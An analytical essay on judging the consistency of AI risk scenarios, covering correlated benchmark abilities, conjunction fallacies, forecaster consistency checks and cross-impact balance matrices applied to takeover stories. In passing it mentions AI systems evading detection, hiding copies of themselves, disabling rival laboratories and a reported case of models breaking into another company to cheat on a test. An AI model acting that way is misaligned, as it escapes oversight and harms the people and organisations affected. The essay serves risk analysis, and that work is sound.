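Some skills that seem separate are correlated. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) compared twelve tests of understanding the physical world with ordinary tests of vision and language. The main dimension of the physical tests had a rank correlation of 0.952 with the main dimension of the ordinary ones. Roughly half of the agreement between pairs of physical tests came from general capability. These results give little support to a scenario in which an AI reads documents very well but can't understand a photograph of a kitchen, though an AI that can answer questions about a kitchen can't necessarily cook in one.

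### Why the scores might rise together

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same table of scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and the scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers can afford to provide them. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models didn't also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data seems to Epoch AI like stronger evidence, though not conclusive.

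For scenarios, this difference matters more than the size of the general factor. In the deep world, an author who gives an AI superhuman planning has good reason to give it superhuman persuasion too. In the contingent world, the author has to ask whether anyone would have paid to develop that persuasion. Customers don't want an AI that can hide from its owners, so skill at evasion could lag far behind the skills they do want, however large the general factor is on existing tests. GPT-6 Astra's unimpressive score on evading detection, compared with its record at breaking into networks, is compatible with this.

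The tests also have a lot in common. Most are cheap to run and easy to score, which makes them easy to train for. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets the large factor it found partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

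Progress over time also inflates the correlations. In a primary school, children with bigger feet read better because they are usually older and have had more lessons. Similarly, a 2025 model beats a 2019 model at almost everything. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own figures, a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

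When Zhu removed the part of each score that release date predicts, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the margin of error on that drop included zero. Kearns did something similar with model size on an older leaderboard, and the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Release date seems to explain some of the general factor, though a good deal of it probably has other causes.

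Using only the adjusted figures would be a mistake, though, because the date matters in most scenarios. If a scenario compares an AI of 2032 with humans, who will be much the same then as now, the general improvement in AI abilities over time is relevant. The adjusted correlation is the better guide when the comparison is with a rival AI released the same month, since both have had the same number of years of progress.

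These correlations don't have to hold for future systems, because they describe language models that developers built in similar ways, often from similar text. AlphaGo, which was built differently, was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. If the AI in a scenario comes from a new kind of training, the correlations among today's models are only weak evidence about its abilities.

### Rising together at different heights

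Correlation also doesn't measure how good the models are at each skill. Suppose every model scores exactly 40 points lower at driving than at mathematics. The two scores would be perfectly correlated, yet every model could be better than people at mathematics and worse at driving. The jaggedness index would detect that gap, but a factor analysis wouldn't.

METR's time horizons show such gaps better. A time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared nine benchmarks. For software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates.

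METR's method can be used to estimate an AI's chance of completing a task from its time horizon. On METR's software tasks, each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. At that rate, an AI with a 100-minute horizon would complete a ten-minute task about 88% of the time, while an AI with a two-minute horizon would complete it about 20% of the time. The same AI could have a 100-minute horizon when it writes code and a two-minute horizon when it has to click on things.

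The gap can also be measured in months. A horizon 50 times shorter is about 5.6 doublings behind, which at four months per doubling is just under two years and matches METR's own estimate of the lag. During that time, an AI has one ability without the other, even though the two are rising together. A scenario that takes place over eighteen months can therefore assume this gap, but one that needs it to last a decade can't, unless the lagging ability stops improving.

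Some abilities improve at different rates. METR estimated that Tesla's self-driving system improved with a doubling time of about 20 months. Over two years, a four-month doubling time multiplies a time horizon by 64, and a 20-month doubling time by 2.3. Both horizons rise, so they are highly correlated over time, but the gap between them widens every year.

These comparisons are rough. Many of the benchmarks had no human timings, so METR estimated task lengths, and it used a different method for driving. METR (2026) later estimated Claude Opus 4.5's software horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) argues that equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty, and that human time may be the wrong measure for robotics. On tests of video understanding, METR found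 that longer videos were hardly any harder for models, so a horizon there would mean very little.

The 2025 figures are also old. Models are far better now, but their abilities still differ between kinds of work. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that ability at tasks a computer can check is still growing exponentially, while models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments, where they fell short of people. METR expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish, so neither a scenario author who assumes that models' judgement will stay poor until 2030 nor a critic of that assumption can cite a measured rate of progress.

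### What correlation does to a story

Suppose abilities A and B each have a probability of 0.5 of existing by the date of the story. If the correlation between these two yes-or-no events is r, the probability of both is 0.25(1 + r). Subtracting that from the probability of A leaves the probability of A without B:

P(A without B) = 0.25(1 − r)

The probability that an AI has the first ability but not the second is 0.25 if the correlation r between them is 0, and 0.05 if r is 0.8. A critic who thinks r is 0.8 will therefore find a story about such an AI one-fifth as likely as a critic who thinks r is 0. The two may argue about the story without noticing that they disagree about r.

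Correlations from the benchmark studies can't be used directly as r, because they relate two sets of scores, while r relates two yes-or-no events. If both scores follow bell curves and "having the ability" means scoring above the midpoint, a score correlation of 0.8 gives an r of about 0.59. The probability of A without B is then about 0.10, double what the formula gives with an r of 0.8. The benchmark correlations are also measured across existing models, while the author is uncertain about a model that doesn't exist.

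When a plot requires several abilities, the probability of having them all is higher if they tend to arrive together. Suppose it needs five abilities, each with a probability of 0.6. If they are independent, the probability of having all five is 0.6 to the power of 5, or about 0.078. If they always arrive together, it is 0.6. It can't be higher than that, because having all five can't be more likely than having the least likely one.

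To combine the two effects, we add a sixth ability, also at 0.6, which the plot requires the AI to lack. For the middle column, we assume bell-shaped scores with a correlation of 0.8 between every pair of abilities.

| What the story needs | Independent | Scores correlated at 0.8 | Always arrive together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five abilities | 7.8% | About 39% | 60% |
| All five, but not the sixth | 3.1% | About 2% | 0% |

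Correlation makes the first story about five times as likely and the second somewhat less likely. Among AIs that have all five abilities, 40% would lack the sixth if the abilities were independent, but only about 5% would if they were correlated.

This gives critics of the brilliant but blind AI a much better argument than calling it inconsistent. An author who relies on general ability to make the brilliance believable can't ignore that it also makes the blindness hard to believe. But the same correlation makes stories about a broadly competent and dangerous AI more likely, so someone who dismisses the paperclip story because abilities rise together should be more worried about an AI that has all of them and a bad goal.

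The argument doesn't apply to weaknesses that a lag explains. If the sixth ability is using a computer screen and the story is set in the two-year window, the probability of that ability is below 0.6, and the author should lower it before doing this arithmetic.

### Why detailed stories seem likely

People are bad at this arithmetic when they rely on intuition. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Judging a combination more likely than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy.

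Professionals make the same error about the future. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the combination a more convincing story.

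A good AI scenario works in the same way. "An AI disables rival laboratories" sounds implausible until the author adds that it first got hold of their training code. The added detail makes the event easier to believe, even though the longer story is less likely. The detail may still be useful, because it can show readers a route they had wrongly thought impossible. But it is a mistake to give the whole story a higher probability than one would have given its parts.

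The psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes experiments with specialists on Canada, where Quebec might have seceded, and on Japan. The specialists gave probabilities to a set of possible futures, worked through detailed scenarios leading to various outcomes, and then gave probabilities again. Imagining each future in detail made it seem more likely, so their probabilities added up to more than one, even though the futures were mutually exclusive. Experts who drew on many different ideas, whom Tetlock calls foxes, were more susceptible than hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea. Foxes usually make better forecasts, but their open-mindedness didn't protect them from this effect.

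In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) measured a similar effect with causes of death. One group of students put the probability that a death had natural causes at 58% on average. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73%.

Anyone who reads a scenario with several endings should therefore ask for a probability for each ending and one for everything else, then check that they add up to 100%. *AI 2027* has two endings, and neither covers a future in which progress stalls in 2028 and little happens for five years. That future also needs a share of the probability.

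### When multiplication makes a risk look too small

Splitting a story into stages and multiplying their probabilities can correct an overestimate, but it can also make the estimate too low. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Giving him a 50% chance at each came to about 2% overall. Trump won. One result can't prove that 2% was wrong, but in hindsight the method missed that a candidate who survives the first stages has shown he is stronger than people thought, so his chances at the later ones should go up. If he has a 50% chance at the first stage and an 80% chance at each later stage he reaches, his overall chance is 16%.

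Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. He says people also tend to avoid assigning probabilities close to one, which matters when there are many stages, and forget that the outcome can happen without some of the listed stages. That last point is again the difference between conjunctive and disjunctive requirements. Multiplying the probabilities along one route gives the probability of that route, which a reader may mistake for the probability of the disaster.

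Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's premises is valid if each probability is conditional on the earlier premises. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) does this with six premises. Carlsmith gave them 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which comes to about 5%, and later raised the total to more than 10%. For the fifth premise, the reader has to imagine that people have already built powerful AI systems that seek power and have done great damage, and then estimate the probability that these systems go on to disempower humanity. This is hard to do honestly, because most people's sense of what is likely comes from the world they live in.

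The more strongly abilities are correlated, the more multiplying their probabilities underestimates the probability of the scenario. A sceptic who gives an AI a 60% chance at each of five abilities and multiplies gets 8%, when the bell-curve example gives 39%. The sceptic has assumed, without saying so, that the abilities are independent. A believer can make the opposite mistake by treating all five as one ability called superintelligence and giving the whole scenario 60%, which implicitly assumes they are perfectly correlated.

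### Checking an author's numbers against each other

A forecast about 2035 can't be scored until then, but we can check now whether its parts are consistent. Paleka and colleagues (2025) test AI forecasters this way in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They generate logically connected questions, such as whether an event will happen and whether it won't, or whether each of two events will happen and whether both will. Then they calculate how much a trader could win by betting against the contradictions in the answers. If a forecaster gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the same election, the trader can bet against both and profit whoever wins.

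Among language models answering many short questions, the more consistent forecasters also tended to have better Brier scores, which measure the squared distance between forecasts and what happened. This makes consistency a useful early sign of quality, but a perfectly consistent forecaster can still be wrong about everything. The finding also may not carry over to a person who has spent a year on one scenario.

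The same test works on a scenario's author and can start with three questions. Let A be "by 2030 an AI can break into most banks" and B be "by 2030 an AI can keep a copy of itself hidden for a year". The tester asks the author for the probability of A, the probability of B if A is true, and the probability of both. The third answer should equal the first multiplied by the second. It is best to ask the questions on different days or mix them with others, since an author who sees all three together will just multiply.

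Suppose the answers are 50%, 40% and 35%. The product is 20%, so the author has overstated the combination by 15 points, probably because the two events make a good story together. If the author would bet at those odds, a critic could take advantage:

- sell the author, for $35, a ticket that pays $100 if both happen
- buy from the author, for $40, a ticket that pays $100 if B happens, with a refund if A doesn't
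- buy from the author, for $20, a ticket that pays $40 if A happens

The critic has paid out $25 more than he took in. If A and B both happen, he collects $140 and pays $100. If only A happens, he collects $40. If A doesn't happen, he gets his $40 back. He nets $40 in each case, so he ends up $15 ahead whatever happens, and he doesn't need to know anything about banks or AI to do it.

A fourth question, how probable B is by itself, shows the link the author assumes between A and B. If A and B each have a probability of 50% and B rises to 90% once A is true, then r is 0.8, as in the earlier example, and an AI with A but not B has a probability of only 5%. A scenario that depends on such an AI is still consistent with these estimates, but the author should state how unlikely they make it.

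The answers are often more useful than the arithmetic. An author who says 90% should be able to explain what connects the two abilities, for example that both depend on finding flaws in software. Asking for counts, such as "in how many of 100 such futures?", also helps, because Tversky and Kahneman found that far fewer people committed the conjunction fallacy when asked for numbers of people instead of percentages.

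Critics should answer the same questions. Someone who calls a scenario absurd but assigns 70% to A, 80% to B given A, and 5% to both together has made the author's mistake in reverse. Multiplying the first two numbers gives 56% for both together, so the critic has to either stop calling the scenario absurd or lower one of those two numbers.

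## Testing combinations of assumptions with a matrix

Asking an author for a few probabilities works well for two abilities. But a scenario with 15 assumptions has 105 pairs, and few authors could keep track of their answers about every pair. Futures researchers have two methods for handling this many pairs. Cross-consistency assessment goes through the pairs and removes combinations that can't occur. Cross-impact balance scores how strongly the assumptions support or undermine each other.

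### Listing the combinations

Both methods start from morphological analysis, which means breaking a problem into parts and listing every way to put the parts together. The analyst chooses the dimensions along which futures could differ and lists a few conditions for each. A scenario takes one condition from each dimension. Here is a small invented example:

| Dimension | First condition | Second condition |
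|---|---|---|
| A: the AI's research ability | A1: expert | A2: far above expert |
| B: the AI's understanding of people | B1: weak | B2: strong |
| C: the defences it faces | C1: today's | C2: AI-enabled |

These assumptions combine into eight scenarios. The brilliant but blind AI that critics complain about combines A2 and B1. If it also attacks a world that hasn't improved its defences, the scenario is A2-B1-C1.

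In a cross-consistency assessment, the analyst takes each pair of conditions from different dimensions and decides whether both could hold at once. If A2 and B1 couldn't hold together, two of the eight scenarios would drop out. The method saves more work on bigger problems, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of pairs. Four dimensions with four conditions each give 256 combinations but only 96 pairs.

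The hard part is deciding which pairs of assumptions can't both be true. An AI with no access to the internet clearly can't also be browsing the web. But "an AI far above experts at research can't be weak at understanding people" is a claim about how training works, and an analyst who removes that pair assumes the claim is true without arguing for it. It is safer to remove a pair only if its assumptions contradict each other by definition or through a causal link that the scenario's author accepts.

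Checking pairs can also miss a contradiction among three assumptions. Suppose three rival AI projects each need 40% of the world's chips. Any two need 80%, so every pair passes, but all three need 120%.

### A study with fifteen million combinations

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, applied morphological analysis to AI risk. They used 14 dimensions, including how capable AI becomes, how fast it gets there, who builds it and how governments respond. Four dimensions have four conditions each and ten have three, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰, or 15,116,544 combinations. The paper gives the total number of conditions as 47, but its appendix defines 46, which is consistent with this calculation.

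Kilian and colleagues surveyed people at AI companies, universities and research groups, and on online forums about AI risk. They received 79 sets of ratings for how likely each condition was and 42 for how much impact it would have. A fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence within days or less, had the highest impact rating, at 88 out of 100, followed by an AI arms race at 86.

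The paper reports a cross-consistency assessment, but the only removed pairs it describes are duplicates, such as a condition paired with itself. Kilian and colleagues kept 1,120 pairs, although 46 conditions can form only 981 pairs across different dimensions. The appendix also defines three separate "superintelligence scenarios", and similar labels appear in the paper's network results. Treating those three as a fifteenth dimension would give 1,119 pairs, one fewer than the study kept. If the extra pairs came from these scenarios, the assessment removed no pair of conditions for being incompatible.

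At least one pair, low capability with a fast takeoff, should have been excluded, because the appendix defines low capability as AI that stays roughly as capable as it was in 2022. Excluding that pair would have eliminated 944,784 combinations, a sixteenth of the total.

Kilian and colleagues gave each pair of conditions the average of their two likelihood ratings. Low capability was rated 0.27 and fast takeoff 0.45, so the impossible combination of the two got 0.36. If we treat these ratings as probabilities, averaging them leads to the conjunction fallacy, because the combination comes out as more likely than low capability alone.

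The experts couldn't have corrected this because they never rated pairs. The researchers told them to evaluate each condition independently. *AI Alternative Futures*, Kilian's online request for participants, had described a plan to rank the consistency of each pair and perhaps interview specialists afterwards. In a reply to a reader, Kilian called the survey "rather ambiguous" and a learning experience.

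The paper reports correlations, some of them very high, such as 0.994 between the dimensions for dominant risk and technical risk. But because people rated the conditions separately, the correlations measure how similarly they rated the conditions, not whether the conditions would occur together.

The final scenarios have the same weakness. Kilian and colleagues sorted the pairs into four futures using a clustering algorithm, which groups items with similar numbers. One future, Emergence, combines a fast takeoff, an arms race and the arrival of advanced AI within 20 years. The algorithm grouped these conditions because respondents had given them similar scores. They fit together quite well as a story, but the algorithm would also have grouped three conditions that contradicted one another if their scores had been similar.

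Another of the four scenarios, Shadow Intelligent Networks, has a problem with its capability assumptions. The paper describes it as a low-capability network of AI agents, but also assigns it a condition called AI ecology, which the appendix defines as systems that evolve to human and superhuman ability in multiple domains. Perhaps each agent is weak and the network as a whole is strong. That would remove the contradiction, but the scenario's description would need to state this. A proper check of the pairs of assumptions would probably have prompted someone to ask about it.

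The study could not have tested for uneven skills because it has only one dimension for capability. That dimension runs from low through moderate and AI ecology to AGI, which the study defines as matching humans in all domains. A system like GPT-6 Astra, which gets a perfect score on very hard mathematics and about half marks for avoiding detection, does not fit anywhere on that scale. Kilian and colleagues were trying to map a wide range of futures, and their dimensions are a useful checklist for that. Testing a capability profile requires splitting the capability dimension into separate skills first.

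### Scoring how assumptions affect each other

Crossing out pairs works for flat contradictions, but most links between capabilities are looser than that. Cross-impact methods, which date from 1968, ask how much one development would help or hinder another. The version most useful here is cross-impact balance, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed in 2001 and published in 2006. The rules, as set out by Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, need only addition:

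1. Score how strongly each condition promotes or hinders every condition in the other dimensions, usually from −3 to +3, with 0 for no direct influence.
2. Choose a scenario. For each condition in a dimension, including those the scenario didn't choose, add up the scores it receives from the scenario's conditions in the other dimensions.
3. The scenario is consistent if, in every dimension, the condition it chose has the highest total. Ties pass.

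In symbols, a scenario passes if the following holds for every dimension j and every condition l in that dimension:

Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

Here zᵢ is the scenario's condition in dimension i, and Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) is the score for its influence on condition l.

Suppose someone fills in the matrix for the invented example like this:

| Influence of | on B1 (weak) | on B2 (strong) | on C1 (today's) | on C2 (AI-enabled) |
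|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: expert research | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| A2: research far above expert | −2 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| B1: weak understanding | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| B2: strong understanding | – | – | +1 | −1 |

The scores in the A2 row assume that great research ability tends to come with a good understanding of people, and that the research which produces such an AI also produces better defences. The measured correlations between skills could help to set the first score. B2 slightly favours today's defences because an AI that understands people might talk them out of an upgrade. All other influences are zero, so A1 and A2 always tie.

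Each pair of scores adds up to zero. Weimer-Jehle recommends this because whatever makes one condition more likely makes its alternatives less likely, but the method doesn't require it. Only the differences within a dimension affect the result.

Take A2-B2-C1, in which an AI that is brilliant at both research and people faces today's defences. C1 gets −2 from A2 and +1 from B2, for a total of −1. C2 gets +2 and −1, for a total of +1. The scenario chose C1, which is 2 points behind, so it fails. The other seven work in the same way:

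| Scenario | Points behind on B | Points behind on C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1-B1-C1 | 0 | 0 | passes |
| A1-B1-C2 | 0 | 2 | fails |
| A1-B2-C1 | 2 | 0 | fails |
| A1-B2-C2 | 2 | 4 | fails |
| A2-B1-C1 | 4 | 4 | fails |
| A2-B1-C2 | 4 | 0 | fails |
| A2-B2-C1 | 0 | 2 | fails |
| A2-B2-C2 | 0 | 0 | passes |

Now suppose someone defending A2-B2-C1 objects that an AI with a strong understanding of people would be far better at preventing upgrades than the matrix assumes. If we raise B2's influence on C1 from +1 to +3 and lower its influence on C2 from −1 to −3, C1 gets a total of +1 and C2 gets −1, so A2-B2-C1 now passes and A2-B2-C2 fails. With +2 and −2, the totals would tie and both would pass.

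The method is most useful for narrowing a disagreement to a question that people can look for evidence about. The author and the critic began by disagreeing about a whole scenario, and they now know that their disagreement depends on how well an AI could talk people out of better defences.

The same change does nothing for A2-B1-C1, because the AI in that scenario doesn't understand people well. The scenario's author has to challenge both beliefs in the A2 row. If great research ability had no effect on either understanding or defences, every total would be zero and the scenario would pass on ties. So the scenario depends on two separate judgements, that great research ability doesn't help an AI understand people and that it doesn't strengthen defences. The unevenness of current systems gives some support to the first. The second depends on whether defenders get to use similar AI in time,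 which people dispute.

An author could also make a scenario pass by denying that any assumption influences another. A matrix of zeros passes all eight scenarios because it contains no influences for them to contradict. Critics should therefore check the zeros as well as the large numbers, and ask for a reason when an obvious influence is missing.

### Following the influences through

Weimer-Jehle also describes a way to repair a failing scenario. The analyst changes each failing condition to the one with the highest total, recalculates, and repeats until the scenario stops changing or starts to cycle. With the original scores, A2-B1-C1 becomes A2-B2-C2 in a single step. The author's own beliefs about cause and effect therefore imply a scenario in which the AI understands people and the world has better defences. An author who needs A2-B1-C1 instead has to add a reason for it.

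The steps don't show the order in which events would happen, though. Weimer-Jehle gives four rules for choosing which conditions to change, and all four lead to the same set of consistent scenarios, but they can go through different steps to get there.

A careful reader might manage three dimensions without a matrix, but larger networks are harder because influences travel indirectly. In Weimer-Jehle's example, five people each agree with a statement, disagree with it or don't care, and they influence one another. Ray, for instance, tends to take the opposite view to Max. Only two of the 243 possible combinations of opinions are consistent: either nobody cares, or Nancy and Max agree and the other three disagree. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both, although neither directly influences the other.

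AI scenarios have indirect links like this too. A company's secrecy might weaken its rivals, which might reduce the pressure to release a model early, which might give the safety team more time. An author who considers only secrecy and safety, without the steps between them, could easily misjudge whether secrecy helps or harms safety.

"Consistent" has a stricter meaning in cross-impact balance than elsewhere in the debate about scenarios. Assumptions are ordinarily consistent if they can all hold together. Cross-impact balance also requires each assumption to be the condition that the others favour most, or to tie for that position. A2-B2-C1 fails this test with the original scores, but those scores don't make it impossible. A critic whose only evidence is a failed cross-impact balance should say that the author's assumptions are in tension, not that they are contradictory.

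### What happened with the climate scenarios

Climate researchers have tried the method on the influential scenarios in the Special Report on Emissions Scenarios, published by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. The report built its scenarios around four storylines about how the world's economy, population and technology might develop. Critics said this style of scenario writing had no adequate way to ensure that a storyline was internally consistent.

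Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, used cross-impact balance to score the four storylines for consistency and found that they varied widely. The method can also construct and rank a very large number of combinations that nobody has written up. They found that the published set underrepresented futures in which development depends heavily on carbon.

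These results depend on the judgements in the matrix, and a storyline with a poor score can still come true. The results should still worry people who write AI scenarios. The climate storylines came from a large international body and were widely used, yet their consistency varied a great deal. A small team that relies on intuition to write about superintelligence has no obvious reason to expect its scenarios to be more consistent.

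The neglected type of future matters more for risk, because a reader who checks only existing stories can find faults in them but won't notice that a dangerous one is missing. AI scenarios probably have such gaps, since authors prefer vivid stories. In the invented example, A1-B1-C1 passes, but few people would write about an AI with ordinary expert ability and poor social skills. Someone should at least ask whether that AI could cause a disaster with today's defences, perhaps because many copies of it are running.

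Kemp-Benedict (2012) concluded in *Telling better stories* that the method should be useful for the next round of climate scenarios. More recently, in *Using Cross-Impact Balance Analysis to Quantify the Internal Consistency*, Song, Zhang and Lu proposed using it to screen energy scenarios before putting them into a computer model. They point out that a model's numbers can add up even when the political and technical assumptions behind them conflict. Spreadsheets about AI growth could have the same problem.

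### Whose judgements go into the matrix

The results of the arithmetic can be no more reliable than the scores. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) lists common problems with expert panels: organisers choose small groups instead of representative ones, forceful members can sway the rest, and the record rarely includes dissent.

Selection is a particular problem for AI risk, since people who work on it full time are more likely to think the risk is serious, and many have read the same books. In the survey by Kilian and colleagues, more experienced people gave ratings closer to the average than people with only basic knowledge, whose ratings varied widely. Kilian and colleagues attribute this to experienced people's more nuanced judgement. Experienced people may also agree more because they have learned the same assumptions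 from each other.

Averaging a panel's scores can hide disagreement that the matrix should expose. Suppose half of the panel thinks that research ability brings an understanding of people, and scores A2's influence as −2 on B1 and +2 on B2. The other half thinks the skills are unrelated and gives zeros. The averages are −1 and +1, which nobody on the panel believes. Any scenario with A2 and B1 then fails by 2 points on B, even though half of the panel sees no conflict between them. It would be better to calculate each person's result separately and report that the panel is split.

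### How much the scores can change

Nobody can tell a +1 from a +2 with much confidence, so a result that depends on the difference is fragile. Kemp-Benedict, Carlsen and Kartha (2019) developed a test for this in *Large-scale scenarios as ‘boundary conditions’* and tried it on an invented matrix about trade, security and economic performance. Four of the matrix's 36 scenarios are consistent. They then allowed each dimension to move to a condition up to three points less favoured than the current one, and let the scenario settle again. The four scenarios merged into two, one with a stagnant, nationalist economy and one with moderate growth and more open trade.

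The test suggests that small disturbances could turn some of the four passing scenarios into one another, so it would be more accurate to present them as two distinct futures than as four.

Ross and Ross instead have their panel give every score a confidence level from 1 to 5. A program then redraws the scores at random many times. The redrawn scores stay close to the panel's figure where confidence is high (a standard deviation of 0.2) and vary most where it is lowest (1.5).

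We can try this on the invented example by giving every score except the zeros the lowest confidence. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, and we ignore the limits of the scale, the three scenarios with the most at stake pass this often:

| Scenario | Share of redrawn matrices in which it passes |
|---|---|
| A2-B2-C2 | about 73% |
| A2-B2-C1 | about 24% |
| A2-B1-C1 | less than 0.1% |

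So even a very unsure panel would have good reason to treat A2-B1-C1 differently from A2-B2-C1. But this calculation covers only random errors. If everyone on the panel is wrong about research ability in the same way, for example because they have all generalised from language models to a quite different kind of AI, redrawing the scores won't reveal the mistake.

### Rare futures and missing ones

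A method that looks for the most favoured conditions is not well suited to studying disasters. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) argues that versions of cross-impact analysis without probabilities are problematic for risk assessment, where the estimate is usually supposed to be no lower than the true risk. Discarding every scenario that fails the consistency test could make the estimate far too low.

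Suppose a scenario has ten dimensions with two conditions each. In every dimension, one condition has a 60% chance and the other 40%, independently of the other dimensions. If the scores reflected those chances, only the scenario with the more likely condition in every dimension would pass, and its probability is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The scenarios that fail, some of which could be catastrophic, would have a combined probability of more than 99%.

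In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) raise a related concern that cross-impact methods using random simulation tend to concentrate on the most likely outcomes and may neglect extreme ones. They encourage AI companies to try cross-impact analysis before important decisions, but recommend asking experts for probabilities instead of scores from −3 to +3. They found no empirical studies of the technique's accuracy.

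Probabilities would help, but people find it hard to give hundreds of them that are consistent with each other. A reasonable compromise is to use the scores to find the few judgements that decide whether a scenario passes, then ask for probabilities only for those. A scenario that fails should stay on the list if its outcome would be terrible, with a note about which influences work against it.

Neither approach can assess a condition that nobody thought to include. In 2022, few people making a matrix would have listed "a model breaks into another company to cheat on a test", which is what OpenAI's models did four years later. Under Kilian and colleagues' dimensions, the incident would probably have counted as one of the "failures", alongside much more ordinary accidents. Cross-impact balance also assumes that the influences stay roughly the same. Ross and Ross acknowledge that their version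 doesn't model a sudden break in how the whole system works, which some AI scenarios describe.

A plain matrix also has no dates, so "AI-enabled defences" could mean defences that arrive the day before an attack or the day after. The author should either fix one date for the whole matrix or make a separate matrix for each period. Ross and Ross do something similar to this second option, moving from 2025 to 2050 in five-year steps. Five-year steps would be much too long for a scenario like *AI 2027*, in which a few months make a large difference.

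### Panels simulated by an AI

The main practical objection to a large matrix is the amount of work it takes to score. Ross and Ross studied Germany's energy transition with 15 factors and three conditions for each, which makes about 14.3 million combinations and requires 1,890 separate scores. They had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, do the scoring by playing five experts in fields such as regulation, technology and public behaviour. They instructed the simulated experts to be argumentative and not to agree too quickly, but still to reach one agreed score for each item and give their reasons.

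The program then ran 10,000 simulations with varied scores. The transcripts of the simulated meetings are more than 250,000 words long, so a reader who doubts a score can look up the argument for it. Human panels rarely leave such a complete record. Ross and Ross say the process can produce a new set of scenarios in days instead of months, and anyone can run it again with different experts.

They also represented influences that don't simply add up. In their matrix, fast permits help expand the electricity grid, and help more when public acceptance is high, so a special rule adds a point when both conditions hold. An AI scenario might need a similar rule for an AI that is good at both hacking and deception, since the two skills together could have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

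However, one model plays all five experts, so their opinions aren't independent. If the model is wrong about permits, all five may make the same mistake, even when they debate each other. Ross and Ross mention using several models as a possible improvement. They present the German study as a proof of concept and don't test whether a human panel would have given similar scores.

A language model has probably been trained on many of the AI risk scenarios that the matrix is supposed to test, and on arguments about them. If its simulated experts' answers include the claim that research ability brings persuasive ability, that claim may only repeat an assumption from a story the author also read. The author could still use the model's reasons as a list of arguments to consider, but a match between its answers and the author's would be weak evidence for the claim.

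Ross and Ross warn that a scenario can pass the matrix test and still contain tensions that become obvious when someone reads it as a narrative. The AI panel in their study therefore had to review the candidate pathways for implausible endings and sudden jumps before choosing one.

### Applying it to a takeover

There is no well-known cross-impact balance study of an AI takeover. Koessler and Schuett's review mentions several other techniques that researchers have used to study takeover by a superintelligence, including fault trees, which work backwards from a disaster to the failures that could produce it. The cross-impact study it mentions is by Kilian and colleagues, who studied AI's future in general and did not ask their survey respondents how one condition would affect another.

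ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, the Stuttgart group that maintains the method, lists about 25 projects, most of them on energy, water or land use and none on AI risk. One project developed threat scenarios for the supply of medicines, including counterfeits and deliberate tampering, so the method can include hostile actors.

A first matrix for a takeover scenario could be small. For the Sable story, the dimensions might be Sable's ability, how well Galvanic's monitors understand it, how closely customers watch their copies, how strictly governments regulate AI, and whether investigators suspect an AI. Two conditions for each dimension would give 32 scenarios and 80 scores. The story's defenders and critics could fill in the matrix separately in an afternoon, then compare the scores on which they differ most.

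They would probably disagree about how Sable's ability affects everyone else. Kraus complains that the story's human weaknesses are especially implausible in a world with such advanced AI. This is a cross-impact judgement, expressed in words, that high ability promotes strict regulation and suspicious investigators. If those influences were given large scores, a scenario with a brilliant Sable and a trusting world would fail the consistency test.

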